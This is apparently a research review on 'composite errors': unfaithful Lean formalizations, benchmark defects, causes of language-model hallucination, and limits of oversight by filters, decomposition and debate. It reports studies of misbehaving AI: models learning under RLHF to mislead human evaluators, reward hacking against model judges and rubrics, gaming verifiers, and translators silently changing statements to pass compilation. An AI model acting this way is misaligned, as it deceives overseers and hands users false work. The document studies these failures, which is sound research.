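A Lean statement about the natural numbers, ℕ, can appear to claim that subtracting one number from another never gives a negative result. That is false in ordinary arithmetic, where 2 − 3 = −1, but Lean accepts a one-line proof because its subtraction on ℕ returns 0 when the result would be negative. If the writer replaces ℕ with ℤ, the integers, the statement becomes false and no proof exists. Isabelle, another proof assistant, uses the same convention, and *ProofAug* (2025) describes correcting benchmark problems because of it.

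A proof checker also accepts theorems whose assumptions contradict each other. Suppose a theorem assumes that n is less than 5 and greater than 7. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem is true whatever it concludes, even 1 = 2. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a real case in the benchmark CombiBench. One problem required that no number smaller than N be a period of a sequence. But zero always counts as a period, because shifting a sequence by zero places changes nothing, so no positive N could meet the condition.

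Word order matters too. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three translations of the theorem that a continuous function f on a compact set K, such as an interval with its endpoints, reaches a maximum. All three are well formed:

| Formal version | Result |
|---|---|
| K is not empty, and some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. | Faithful, with "K is not empty" as an assumption |
| The same, without assuming that K is not empty | False, because an empty set has no points |
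| For every y in K, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x). | Trivially true, by choosing x = y |

Nobody can prove the second version, so only the third can mislead someone who trusts the proof checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives another example that cannot be proved. It is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This version does not exclude zero, so it is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A proof therefore shows that the formal statement is true, but the statement may still be weaker than the theorem.

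### How often does a translation change the meaning?

Autoformalization is the use of AI to translate mathematics into formal language. If a Lean file contains only a statement, compiling it confirms only that the symbols exist and fit together. If the file also contains a proof, Lean checks the proof too.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) shows that a file can compile without correctly translating its source. In the first run of its translation system, all five output files were empty, and an empty file compiles. After the developers required a definition, one file defined the key concept simply as `True`. They ruled that out too, and the next file had a correct definition but no theorem. Another translated only one direction of an "if and only if" statement.

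*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight systems could translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10. The best system, GPT-5.2 with search tools and feedback from Lean, produced 198 translations that compiled (87.2%), but the judges accepted only 131 (57.7%). Three human reviewers examined the other 67 and confirmed that 54 were unfaithful, so at least 27% of the translations that compiled had the wrong meaning.

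Feedback from Lean increased the number of translations the judges accepted, but it also led to many of these errors. Without tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. When it could see Lean's error messages and revise, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The number that compiled but failed the judges rose from 9 to 76. A model can remove an error message by changing what the statement means, much as repairing an invalid SMILES string usually produces the wrong molecule.

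Unfaithful translation is a particular problem when somebody wants to find a mistake in the original. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged the translations of 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithful, compared with 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the translator silently corrected a student's small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, to make the step compile. Lean would then check the corrected step instead of the student's.

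Newer models do much better on textbook statements. Zhang and colleagues also tested two models without tools, and 94.3% of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 96.0% of Claude Opus 5.5's compiled. GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83.3% of each model's translations. A closer review by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real errors in only 4 of the 54 rejected translations. But nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and both tested models may have seen the textbooks in training.

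Research-level mathematics is harder to translate faithfully. In *SHADOWBENCH*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models 178 problems at postgraduate to research level and asked for both a statement and a proof. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and extra Lean tools, produced 110 files that compiled, but only 20 were faithful by the team's test. On an older undergraduate benchmark, averaged over 16 models, the share of translations that were faithful was only 2.1 percentage points below the share that compiled. The undergraduate statements are shorter and usually have one conclusion, so there are fewer chances to leave something out.

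### How to judge faithfulness

Expert review is the usual standard for judging formal translations, but experts disagree. One textbook statement says that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The statement assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, defines the inverse of any non-invertible matrix to be the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions in the Lean translation but does not contain the identity. Zhang and colleagues' three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

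Back-translation takes less work. One model translates the formal statement back into English, and another compares the result with the original. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found that this method can accept far too many translations. On competition problems, it accepted 97.5% of the translations from a system called Herald, while human reviewers accepted 62.7%. Back-translation may hide the details that matter, since `a - b` becomes "a minus b" in English whatever kind of numbers `a` and `b` are.

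Lean can also test whether a translation is equivalent to a reference statement that experts have approved, by proving that each implies the other. But any two true statements imply each other in ordinary logic, so 2 + 2 = 4 is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. A useful test therefore has to restrict which proofs count, for example by requiring short ones that use the other statement, so it can fail to prove two faithful translations equivalent. When Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of accepted translations, such a test proved 113 equivalent and couldn't settle the other 70.

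Han and colleagues try to reduce this problem by splitting the reference theorem into smaller statements, which they call shadows. For the theorem "every multiple of 6 is a multiple of 2 and of 3", the shadows could be "every multiple of 6 is a multiple of 2" and "every multiple of 6 is a multiple of 3". Lean first confirms that the shadows together are equivalent to the reference. The translation must then imply each shadow, and the shadows together must imply the translation. A translation that leaves out the claim about multiples of 3 fails on the second shadow.

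Two experts judged the files from six system configurations that compiled. The published rates correspond to 199 unfaithful files and 43 faithful ones:

| Check | Unfaithful files caught | Faithful files wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 0 of 199 | 0 of 43 |
| Vote by three language models | 186 of 199 | 39 of 43 |
| Proved equivalence to one reference | 187 of 199 | 35 of 43 |
| Shadows | 199 of 199 | 3 of 43 |

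The language models rejected 93% of the unfaithful files but also 91% of the faithful ones, so their verdicts barely distinguished the two. Shadows did much better, but experts have to approve a reference for every theorem first. That is practical for a benchmark but not for a new theorem that nobody has formalized.

Language models were better judges of the textbook statements. The human reviews of GPT-5.2's translations imply that the two judges caught roughly 90% of the unfaithful ones and wrongly rejected about 10% of the faithful ones. Zhang and colleagues also report that the judges agreed with human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations (91.5%) by another system, Aristotle, but accepting every translation that compiled would have agreed with the reviewers on 53.

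As translators improve, unfaithful translations become rarer, so a larger share of a judge's rejections are mistakes. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a judge is wrong about 10% of faithful and 10% of unfaithful translations, 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of translations are unfaithful, but only 8% are correct when 1% are unfaithful. This probably explains much of GPT-5.2's poor record in judging the newer models. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 accepted one translation and rejected another that Lean proved equivalent.

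Using several judges doesn't solve the problem if they disagree or share the same blind spots. In *FormalScience* (2026), the verdicts of two language models correlated at only 0.28 to 0.37.

### Errors in the benchmarks themselves

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five widely used benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings about possible hazards, such as subtraction of natural numbers or division by zero, which Lean defines as zero. The checkers proved a defect in 398 cases. Half of these came from one benchmark that had declared its problems as axioms, so a model could "prove" a problem by citing it.

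A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement matches its English version. To find mismatches, researchers had language models check 92 problems for six kinds of error. GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it flagged were real.

These defects can lower a model's score by making a statement impossible to prove, or raise it by making one too easy. Ospanov and colleagues tested a translation model combined with a proving model on a benchmark of competition problems. Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the test problems, but only 49.2% proved the problem as the competition had set it. After the team corrected the benchmark, the figures were 74.2% and 69.7%.

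### Making the statement short enough to read

The Riemann hypothesis proof shows how mathematicians handle the gap. Its 17 million lines prove a statement that was already in Mathlib and that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. A reader can learn what the proof establishes from that short file and the definitions behind it.

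The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends this method for proofs from untrusted sources, including AI-generated ones that nobody has reviewed. It still lists human error in the trusted statement among the remaining risks.

A short statement can depend on very long definitions. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement needs about 5,600 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups, and considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable, because a definition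 that left out a group would normally make the classification false and impossible to prove, but an overly broad definition could still go unnoticed.

Shared libraries reduce this work because many projects can use the same reviewed definitions. Mathlib has over 100,000 definitions and more than 700 contributors, according to Hales. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues argue for expanding such libraries carefully instead of formalizing everything as quickly as possible. Some subjects need few definitions. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses conjectures about integer sequences partly because they involve mostly whole numbers and simple operations, which are relatively hard to mistranslate.

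*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 formal statements that Google DeepMind and its collaborators maintain. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. Contributors also test new definitions by proving simple facts about them. For a definition of "prime", they might prove that 7 is prime and 1 is not. The collection has 2,144 of these test statements.

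AI provers regularly try to prove and disprove the collection's statements, and a surprisingly easy proof often reveals a mistranslation. The maintainers have fixed 291 mistranslations so far. An audit of 100 statements from an early release found 14 that were unfaithful to the original claims. Only three of these were weaker than the original, while four were impossible to prove and seven differed slightly without being easier to prove.

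A valid proof may not clearly settle the intended problem. In 2025, the AI system Aristotle proved a formal version of a problem by Paul Erdős. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that Aristotle exploited a version weaker than the one Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the formal statement had an unintended extra assumption, but that the proof didn't use it. Both accept the proof and disagree only about how the problem was formulated.

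Writing the statement before anyone has a proof prevents the prover from choosing a more convenient statement. When OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an external force, it used a statement already in the DeepMind collection, with only technical changes.

Readers also need to check which theorem a file proves. OpenAI's October release of mathematics papers included Lean code for 290 theorems, but the Xena post's author found that about 38 of the files don't state their paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that they did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper, so the Lean proof, though valid, doesn't verify the conjecture.

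Instructions to AI translators can help too. The prompt in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) tells the model to keep the statement faithful even if the model can't finish the proof. The proof checker gives a warning when a proof is unfinished, but not when a complete proof is of an altered statement.

### Programs that meet the wrong specification

Verified software has the same gap. Engineers write a specification, a formal description of what a program should do, and prove that the program meets it. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Requiring the output to contain every number in the input, and no others, rules out that program but still allows one that turns 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2. The specification must also require each number to appear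 the same number of times in both lists.

Real specifications are much longer. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite the verification of seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers had to revise the formal specification many times to match the behavior they wanted.

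## Why do language models produce these errors?

Language models make composite errors partly because of the statistics of their training text and partly because of how they respond to familiar names. Weak checks then let these errors survive, while filters remove other kinds of error and leave the composite ones behind.

### Common parts, rare combinations

Suppose a very simple model learns from two true sentences, "Adams studies owls in Norway" and "Baker studies owls in Peru". It chooses each new word based only on the two words before it. After "owls in", both countries are equally likely, so half of its sentences about Adams will end in "Peru". "Adams studies owls in Peru" is a composite error, even though the training text contains no errors and includes every three-word sequence in that sentence.

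Modern models use far more context and would easily avoid this mistake, but rare facts cause a similar problem. Names, journals and years recur throughout the training text, while a particular combination of them may appear only once or not at all.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model trained only on true statements should still make errors. Their main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. The argument has four steps:

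1. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once.
2. By a statistical result that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further birthday statements would then concern people the text has not covered.
3. A model that imitates the text closely will therefore produce birthdays for such people about 20% of the time.
4. It has no information about those dates, and 364 of the 365 possible answers are wrong.

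So the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. In simplified form, the result is:

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

Miscalibration measures how far a model's probabilities depart from the true frequencies. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors but is badly miscalibrated, because it no longer imitates its training text. The result applies to a model trained only to imitate text, before developers train it further to be useful.

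*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the theory on simple models like the one in the owl example. The error rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved the errors in some cases, but it made the models' probabilities less accurate.

The theory explains errors in references less well than errors in birthdays. Kalai and Vempala point out in an earlier version of the work, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), that references to a published paper usually appear more than once. The theory therefore doesn't imply that models must get them wrong, and these errors may have another cause, such as a model's limited capacity.

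Language models seem to need much more repetition to learn some details of a reference than others. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) checked 100 references that GPT-4.1 produced across 20 areas of computer science. The model learned titles and first authors earliest. It needed far more repetition to learn venues and numbers, and had essentially not learned publication years. Its accuracy began to improve markedly at around 90 citations per paper, and above about 1,200 citations it reproduced references almost word for word.

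A model that has learned a paper's title and first author but not its venue can easily produce a composite error by filling the gap with a common venue. Repetition in training doesn't always prevent such errors. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 could confuse even highly cited papers if their titles and authors overlapped, although citation count is only a rough guide to how often a paper appeared in training. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), which also tested GPT-4.1, adds that the output format used in its tests effectively prevented the model from answering "I don't know".

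### Tests that reward a guess

Later training could teach a model to decline to answer when it lacks the facts, but most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know".

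They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match it. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer would earn one point and a wrong answer would lose nine. If a model is exactly 90% confident, its expected score from answering would be (0.9 × 1) − (0.1 × 9) = 0 points, the same as from declining. *Nature* published a revised version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in May 2026.

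The grading argument explains why a model answers at all, but not whether the wrong answer will be a composite. That depends on what the model has learned. If the parts were common in its training data and the combination was rare, its best guess will probably consist of real parts.

### A familiar name can switch off a refusal

When asked to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". This paper is famous in Karpathy's field, but he did not write it. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

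Anthropic investigated the difference in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), part of its Transformer Circuits Thread. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to particular ideas, and traced how features strengthen or suppress each other. They found the following mechanism:

1. Any question from a user activates "can't answer" features, which lead the model to decline.
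2. A name the model does not recognize activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen this response.
3. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress both of the other groups.
4. With the refusal suppressed, the model gives a plausible answer.

For example, the model declined to name a sport for "Michael Batkin" but answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, and sometimes chess.

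Several of the same features were active for the Karpathy question, but more weakly than for the Jordan question. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The mechanism works like an existence check on the author's name, so a familiar name passes even if the model has not learned which papers that person wrote.

This is good evidence about one error, but the researchers caution that they found only part of the mechanism. Their interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Artificially activating the "unknown name" features also did not make the model decline the question about Jordan.

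### Does the mechanism appear in other models?

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2025) had already found similar features in other models. Changing them could make a model refuse questions about familiar people or invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) partly confirms this. It tested Google's Gemma-4-12B on 42 well-known athletes. The model refused to discuss seven of them, mostly those with the weakest familiarity signal, and weakening the signal further produced more refusals. But for unknown and invented names, a separate signal later in the model predicted which ones it would refuse, and the strength of the familiarity signal did not.

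*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 factual questions, including 153 about obscure facts that its training data probably contained. The model got about two-thirds of the obscure questions wrong and refused none of them. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly every question of that kind mentioned a year. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on the date rather than on whether the model knows the answer.

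Kazei could make the model's wrong answers begin like refusals by pushing the model's internal state in a single direction, but only about a third of them continued as refusals. No single feature marked the wrong answers, but *HalluSAE* (2026) reports features that are most active when a model replaces one name with another, and different features for wrong numbers. The findings may differ because the models and questions differed. They may also be compatible, since a feature can be active in many such errors without marking all of them.

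### Errors that look like recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence from model internals on composite errors. It separates errors that draw on a real association from those that do not. "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" is an error of the first kind, because Obama has strong ties to Chicago but was born in Honolulu. The person and the city are both real, but the stated relation between them is false. An example of the second kind is a random birthplace for a person the model has barely encountered.

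The team sorted the errors by blocking the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model produces its answer. If this changed the model's predictions a lot, they classed the error as "associated". Of Llama-3-8B's 8,787 wrong answers, 1,406 (16%) were associated.

Associated errors looked much like correct recall inside the model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, existing detectors scored 0.48 to 0.69 at telling associated errors from correct answers, and 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors. After the model was trained to refuse, its refusal rate was also lower for associated errors (33%) than for the rest (82%).

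The model again made fewer mistakes about famous people, but a larger share of those mistakes were associated, which made them hard to distinguish from knowledge. It was nearly always wrong about the subjects least viewed on Wikipedia, but only about 1% of those errors were associated. For the most-viewed subjects, it was right 52% of the time, and about 29% of its errors were associated. These tests used small models from 2024, and larger ones may be better at separating associated errors from knowledge.

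### What a filter leaves behind

Filters can make composites dominate even if models produce them no more often than other errors. Suppose a model writes 1,000 references, of which 50 contain a bad part, such as an invented DOI, and another 50 are composites. A filter that checks each part perfectly has this effect:

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct references | 900 | 900 |
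| References with a bad part | 50 | 0 |
| Composite errors | 50 | 50 |
| Error rate | 100 of 1,000 = 10% | 50 of 950 = 5.3% |
| Composites as a share of errors | 50% | 100% |

The filter nearly halves the error rate, but every remaining error is a composite, and running the filter again would remove none of them.

Asking the model to replace each rejected reference until the replacement passes would not help either. If the replacements had the same mix of errors, the final 1,000 references would contain about 53 composites, slightly more than at the start.

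The same filter gives a much worse result when the task is harder. If 850 of the 1,000 references have a bad part, 50 are composites and only 100 are correct, then 150 pass and one in three is false. More attempts can't improve that proportion. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites work by Stroebl and colleagues that describes the same limit for programs. If the tests pass some incorrect programs, resampling until a program passes can't overcome that flaw, however much computing power is available.

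Selection of this kind happens at many points, such as when an editor rejects dead links or a package manager reports a missing name. It could help explain why merged package names and recombined author lists get past so many checks, but it can't explain why a model writes them. Some of the pattern comes from the models themselves. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that models acting as verifiers rejected a smaller share of wrong answers from stronger models than from weaker ones. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, while stronger models carried an early mistake consistently through the whole answer. This finding concerns reasoning errors in general, not composites in particular.

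### Training against a check that people can fool

A filter only discards outputs, but training changes what the model writes. Suppose a developer rewards the model in the example for passing the filter. If the model learns to replace the 50 invented DOIs with the correct ones, the error rate falls to 5%. If it learns to replace them with real DOIs from other papers, the 1,000 references will contain 100 composites, none of which the filter will catch, and the error rate will remain at 10%.

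Nobody seems to have run this experiment with references and counted the composites. The closest studies concern hard-to-spot errors in general and test for reward hacking, in which a model scores higher on an imperfect check without doing the task better.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported an influential early result. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that people would approve, usually as predicted by a second model called a reward model. The team trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs, rewarding the second for passing the two easiest tests of each problem.

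People then judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions of each kind. The 35 evaluators of the story answers had three minutes for each, and the ten students who evaluated programs had ten minutes and could write their own tests. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs:

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
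| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterward some wrong programs passed all three to five tests. Some of the misleading answers about stories quoted real passages that did not support the answer, which is a composite error, while others invented statistics.

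### Was the experiment fair?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the setup may explain much of this result. The training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models did not receive the stories, so they could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded.

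Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward model. They supplied enough of each story, switched to a newer Llama model, and had it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not test the other two settings or repeat the human evaluation.

Their results don't fully support their explanation, though, because the missing text can't have been the only cause of the reward hacking. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward hacking did not return.

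Wen's team defends the design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They say that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that real evaluators often lack the time to read a long source. On that view, the experiment shows what can happen when a judge doesn't consult the source. A false citation gets past a reviewer in the same way when the reviewer never opens the cited paper. The experiment is weak evidence about training with a better-informed judge.

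### Training against model judges

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school math problems, rewarding answers that the same model judged correct without seeing the right answer. Zhou found clear reward hacking: the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

The errors also became more convincing to models not involved in the training. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. Even when three judges from different families had to agree, they accepted 55%. When Zhou rewarded answers for being correct, the judge's acceptance rate did not rise faster than accuracy, so the problem came from the judge's rewards. The false answers were neatly structured but had wrong arithmetic, and Zhou did not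 test whether they were assembled from valid parts.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, its initial accuracy was about 76–88%, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy shrank to 9–13 percentage points. The gap cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a more accurate model has less room to exploit a judge.

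When prompted to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Making it commit to its own answer before using the one under review cut this to 1.2%. When this stricter judge was used as a training reward, false approvals stayed at zero. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem itself.

### Training against weak tests

Training against an imperfect check doesn't always make errors harder to see. Zhang trained small programming models on 250 tasks under two conditions that differed only in the tests. In one, a program earned a reward for passing the task's original tests, about three on average. In the other, it had to pass a different set of about 105.

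After 400 training steps, the models trained on the weak tests did only 0.20 percentage points worse on new tasks, even though they had earned rewards for bad code. Zhang examined all 2,821 of the main model's programs that earned a reward from the weak tests but failed the larger set. Of these, 48% were truly wrong, and the rest failed for reasons such as faults in the larger set.

But the share of false passes did not grow during training, and untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. In nine of the 11 groups of recurring errors Zhang looked at, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained model's false passes as among the trained model's. Like the filter in the example, the weak tests selected errors the models already made. These wrong programs are close to composites, since they run and pass some tests but don't do what the task requires.

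Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models or longer training could give a different result. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which false rewards did much more damage, and at worst made training collapse, when they consistently favored the same errors. This matters for composites because an existence check accepts the same false combination every time, so its mistakes don't average out.

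### Rubrics and missing rules

Developers also train models with rubrics, lists of criteria that a model judge marks as met or not met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training judge's marks with those of three stronger judges, which must all agree. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) counts the criteria that a training judge marks as met and a stronger judge rejects. To reduce such cases, it randomly leaves out some criteria during training, so the model can't keep optimizing for the same list.

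*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such false marks to judges' biases, such as a preference for long answers. Each false mark is a failure to check a single criterion, so it isn't a composite error. An answer that really meets every criterion but fails as a whole would be much closer to one. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites evidence of this too, with models learning to satisfy the letter of a rubric while the overall quality of their answers falls.

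*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) gives the clearest example of correct parts without the right relation between them. Models had to find a general rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained on automatically checked rewards, including GPT-5, often listed the direction of each train instead. Such a list can pass a check against the examples because every entry is correct, but it contains no rule. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which were not trained this way, did not take the shortcut. Checking the same answer against an equivalent version of the problem catches it. If the trains are renamed, a rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names fails.

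## Can a weaker overseer judge a whole answer by checking its parts?

Suppose an AI system writes a long assessment of a new drug, and no single reviewer knows enough to judge it. One hope for scalable oversight, called factored cognition, is to split the assessment into questions that ordinary reviewers or weaker AI models can answer, then combine their answers. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) describes the smaller tasks as "predominantly independent", so many people or models can work on them at once.

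In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), a language model lists subquestions, answers them, and then uses the results to answer the original question. Iterated amplification, a related training method, repeats the process on a larger scale. As Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), developers train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks, let a person solve bigger tasks with that model's help, and train another model to imitate the pair. Each repetition produces a model that imitates a larger tree of small tasks.

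Factored cognition includes some joint checks, because whoever combines the answers has to decide whether together they settle the larger question. But these checks work only if every important link comes up at some combining step and the short answers contain enough detail to test it.

Splitting a question can also produce subquestions that miss its point. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which crowd workers answered subquestions. One task was to decide whether an AI assistant in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. In the three failures the team examined, the subquestions were only about the conversation's topic, so even perfect answers could not have revealed the deception. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, splitting lowered the score by 41.7 percentage points to 8.3%, mainly because the workers lacked the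 knowledge. These questions normally have four options, so 8.3% is worse than guessing and may partly reflect a small sample. The team concluded that splitting helps when the subproblems are independent and hurts when someone has to consider the whole problem.

### 100 parts and 4,950 pairs

An overseer who checks each part of a 100-part answer alone makes 100 checks but may test none of the links between parts. The answer has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of parts. At one minute per check, checking every part takes less than two hours, while checking every pair takes more than 80. If exactly one pair is wrong and the overseer checks 100 pairs at random, the chance of finding it is 100/4,950, or about 2%. Some errors appear only when the overseer compares three parts, as with the statements about who works in which building, and 100 parts form 161,700 groups of three.

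Most pairs don't matter. Suppose the 100 parts are the fields of 20 references, each with an author, title, venue, year and DOI. Only fields in the same reference have to match, and one DOI lookup tests all five. The overseer could cover the important links with 20 lookups and 20 checks of whether a source supports the claim it's cited for, which makes 40 checks instead of 4,950.

This shortcut requires knowing where the links are, which is harder in an essay. Suppose an essay has 100 statements, ten reviewers each check and summarize a different ten, and an editor reads the ten summaries. The reviewers see 10 × 45 = 450 pairs of statements. The other 4,500 pairs are split between two reviewers. If one reviewer's statement says that a drug trial ended in March and another reviewer's says that its last patient joined in May, the editor can notice the contradiction only if both dates are in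 the summaries.

### Letting an opponent choose what to check

In AI safety via debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Each system has a reason to find errors in the other's answer and point them out, so the judge doesn't have to search for them.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One model writes the code, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value. They trace the function step by step, narrowing their disagreement to one small fact, such as which version of a library the company uses. A person can check that fact without understanding the rest of the code.

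In theory, such a judge needs to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyze a calculation made of simple steps, each of which combines two earlier values:

1. One debater writes down the result of every step.
2. The opponent names one step as wrong.
3. The judge reads that step's result and its two inputs, and checks whether they fit.

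For a calculation with s steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 binary digits, or about 23 for a million steps. Most of these digits just specify where to look. The final check is a joint check because it compares a result with its inputs. Similarly, an opponent who knew which of the 4,950 pairs was wrong could identify it with 13 binary digits.

The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the opponent always finds the error. Under that assumption, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes problems that could take too long to solve directly.

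Composite errors caused trouble in experiments with human debaters and judges, which Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020). The rules made a debater choose one of the opponent's claims to dispute. A dishonest debater could therefore make only true claims that were misleading together, leaving the honest debater nothing to dispute. Barnes and Christiano fixed this by adding a question to every round about which answer the claims support, so a debater could also dispute the link between the claims and the answer.

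### Errors that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano found no fix for another problem, which they call obfuscated arguments. Such an argument has a false conclusion and at least one flawed step, but neither debater knows where the flaw is. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can argue as follows:

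1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.
3. So it has no prime factors other than itself.

At least one of the first two claims must be false, but finding out which would be a step toward factoring the number, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater can divide each range into smaller ranges, and almost every small range will contain no factor.

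Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because the two sides' arguments look so different. They were more worried by debates on physics problems, such as one about icebergs, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they had studied. In such an argument, the debater keeps adding relevant claims, each with about an even chance of being true if the main answer is wrong. Ten independent claims of this kind would all be true only about once in 1,000 times, so the argument would almost certainly contain a false one, but the opponent might not be able to tell which.

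Honest arguments can look just as complicated. Two honest arguments in the physics debates had around 30 claims each, with less than half of their structure written out. To favor the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single small claim, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable.

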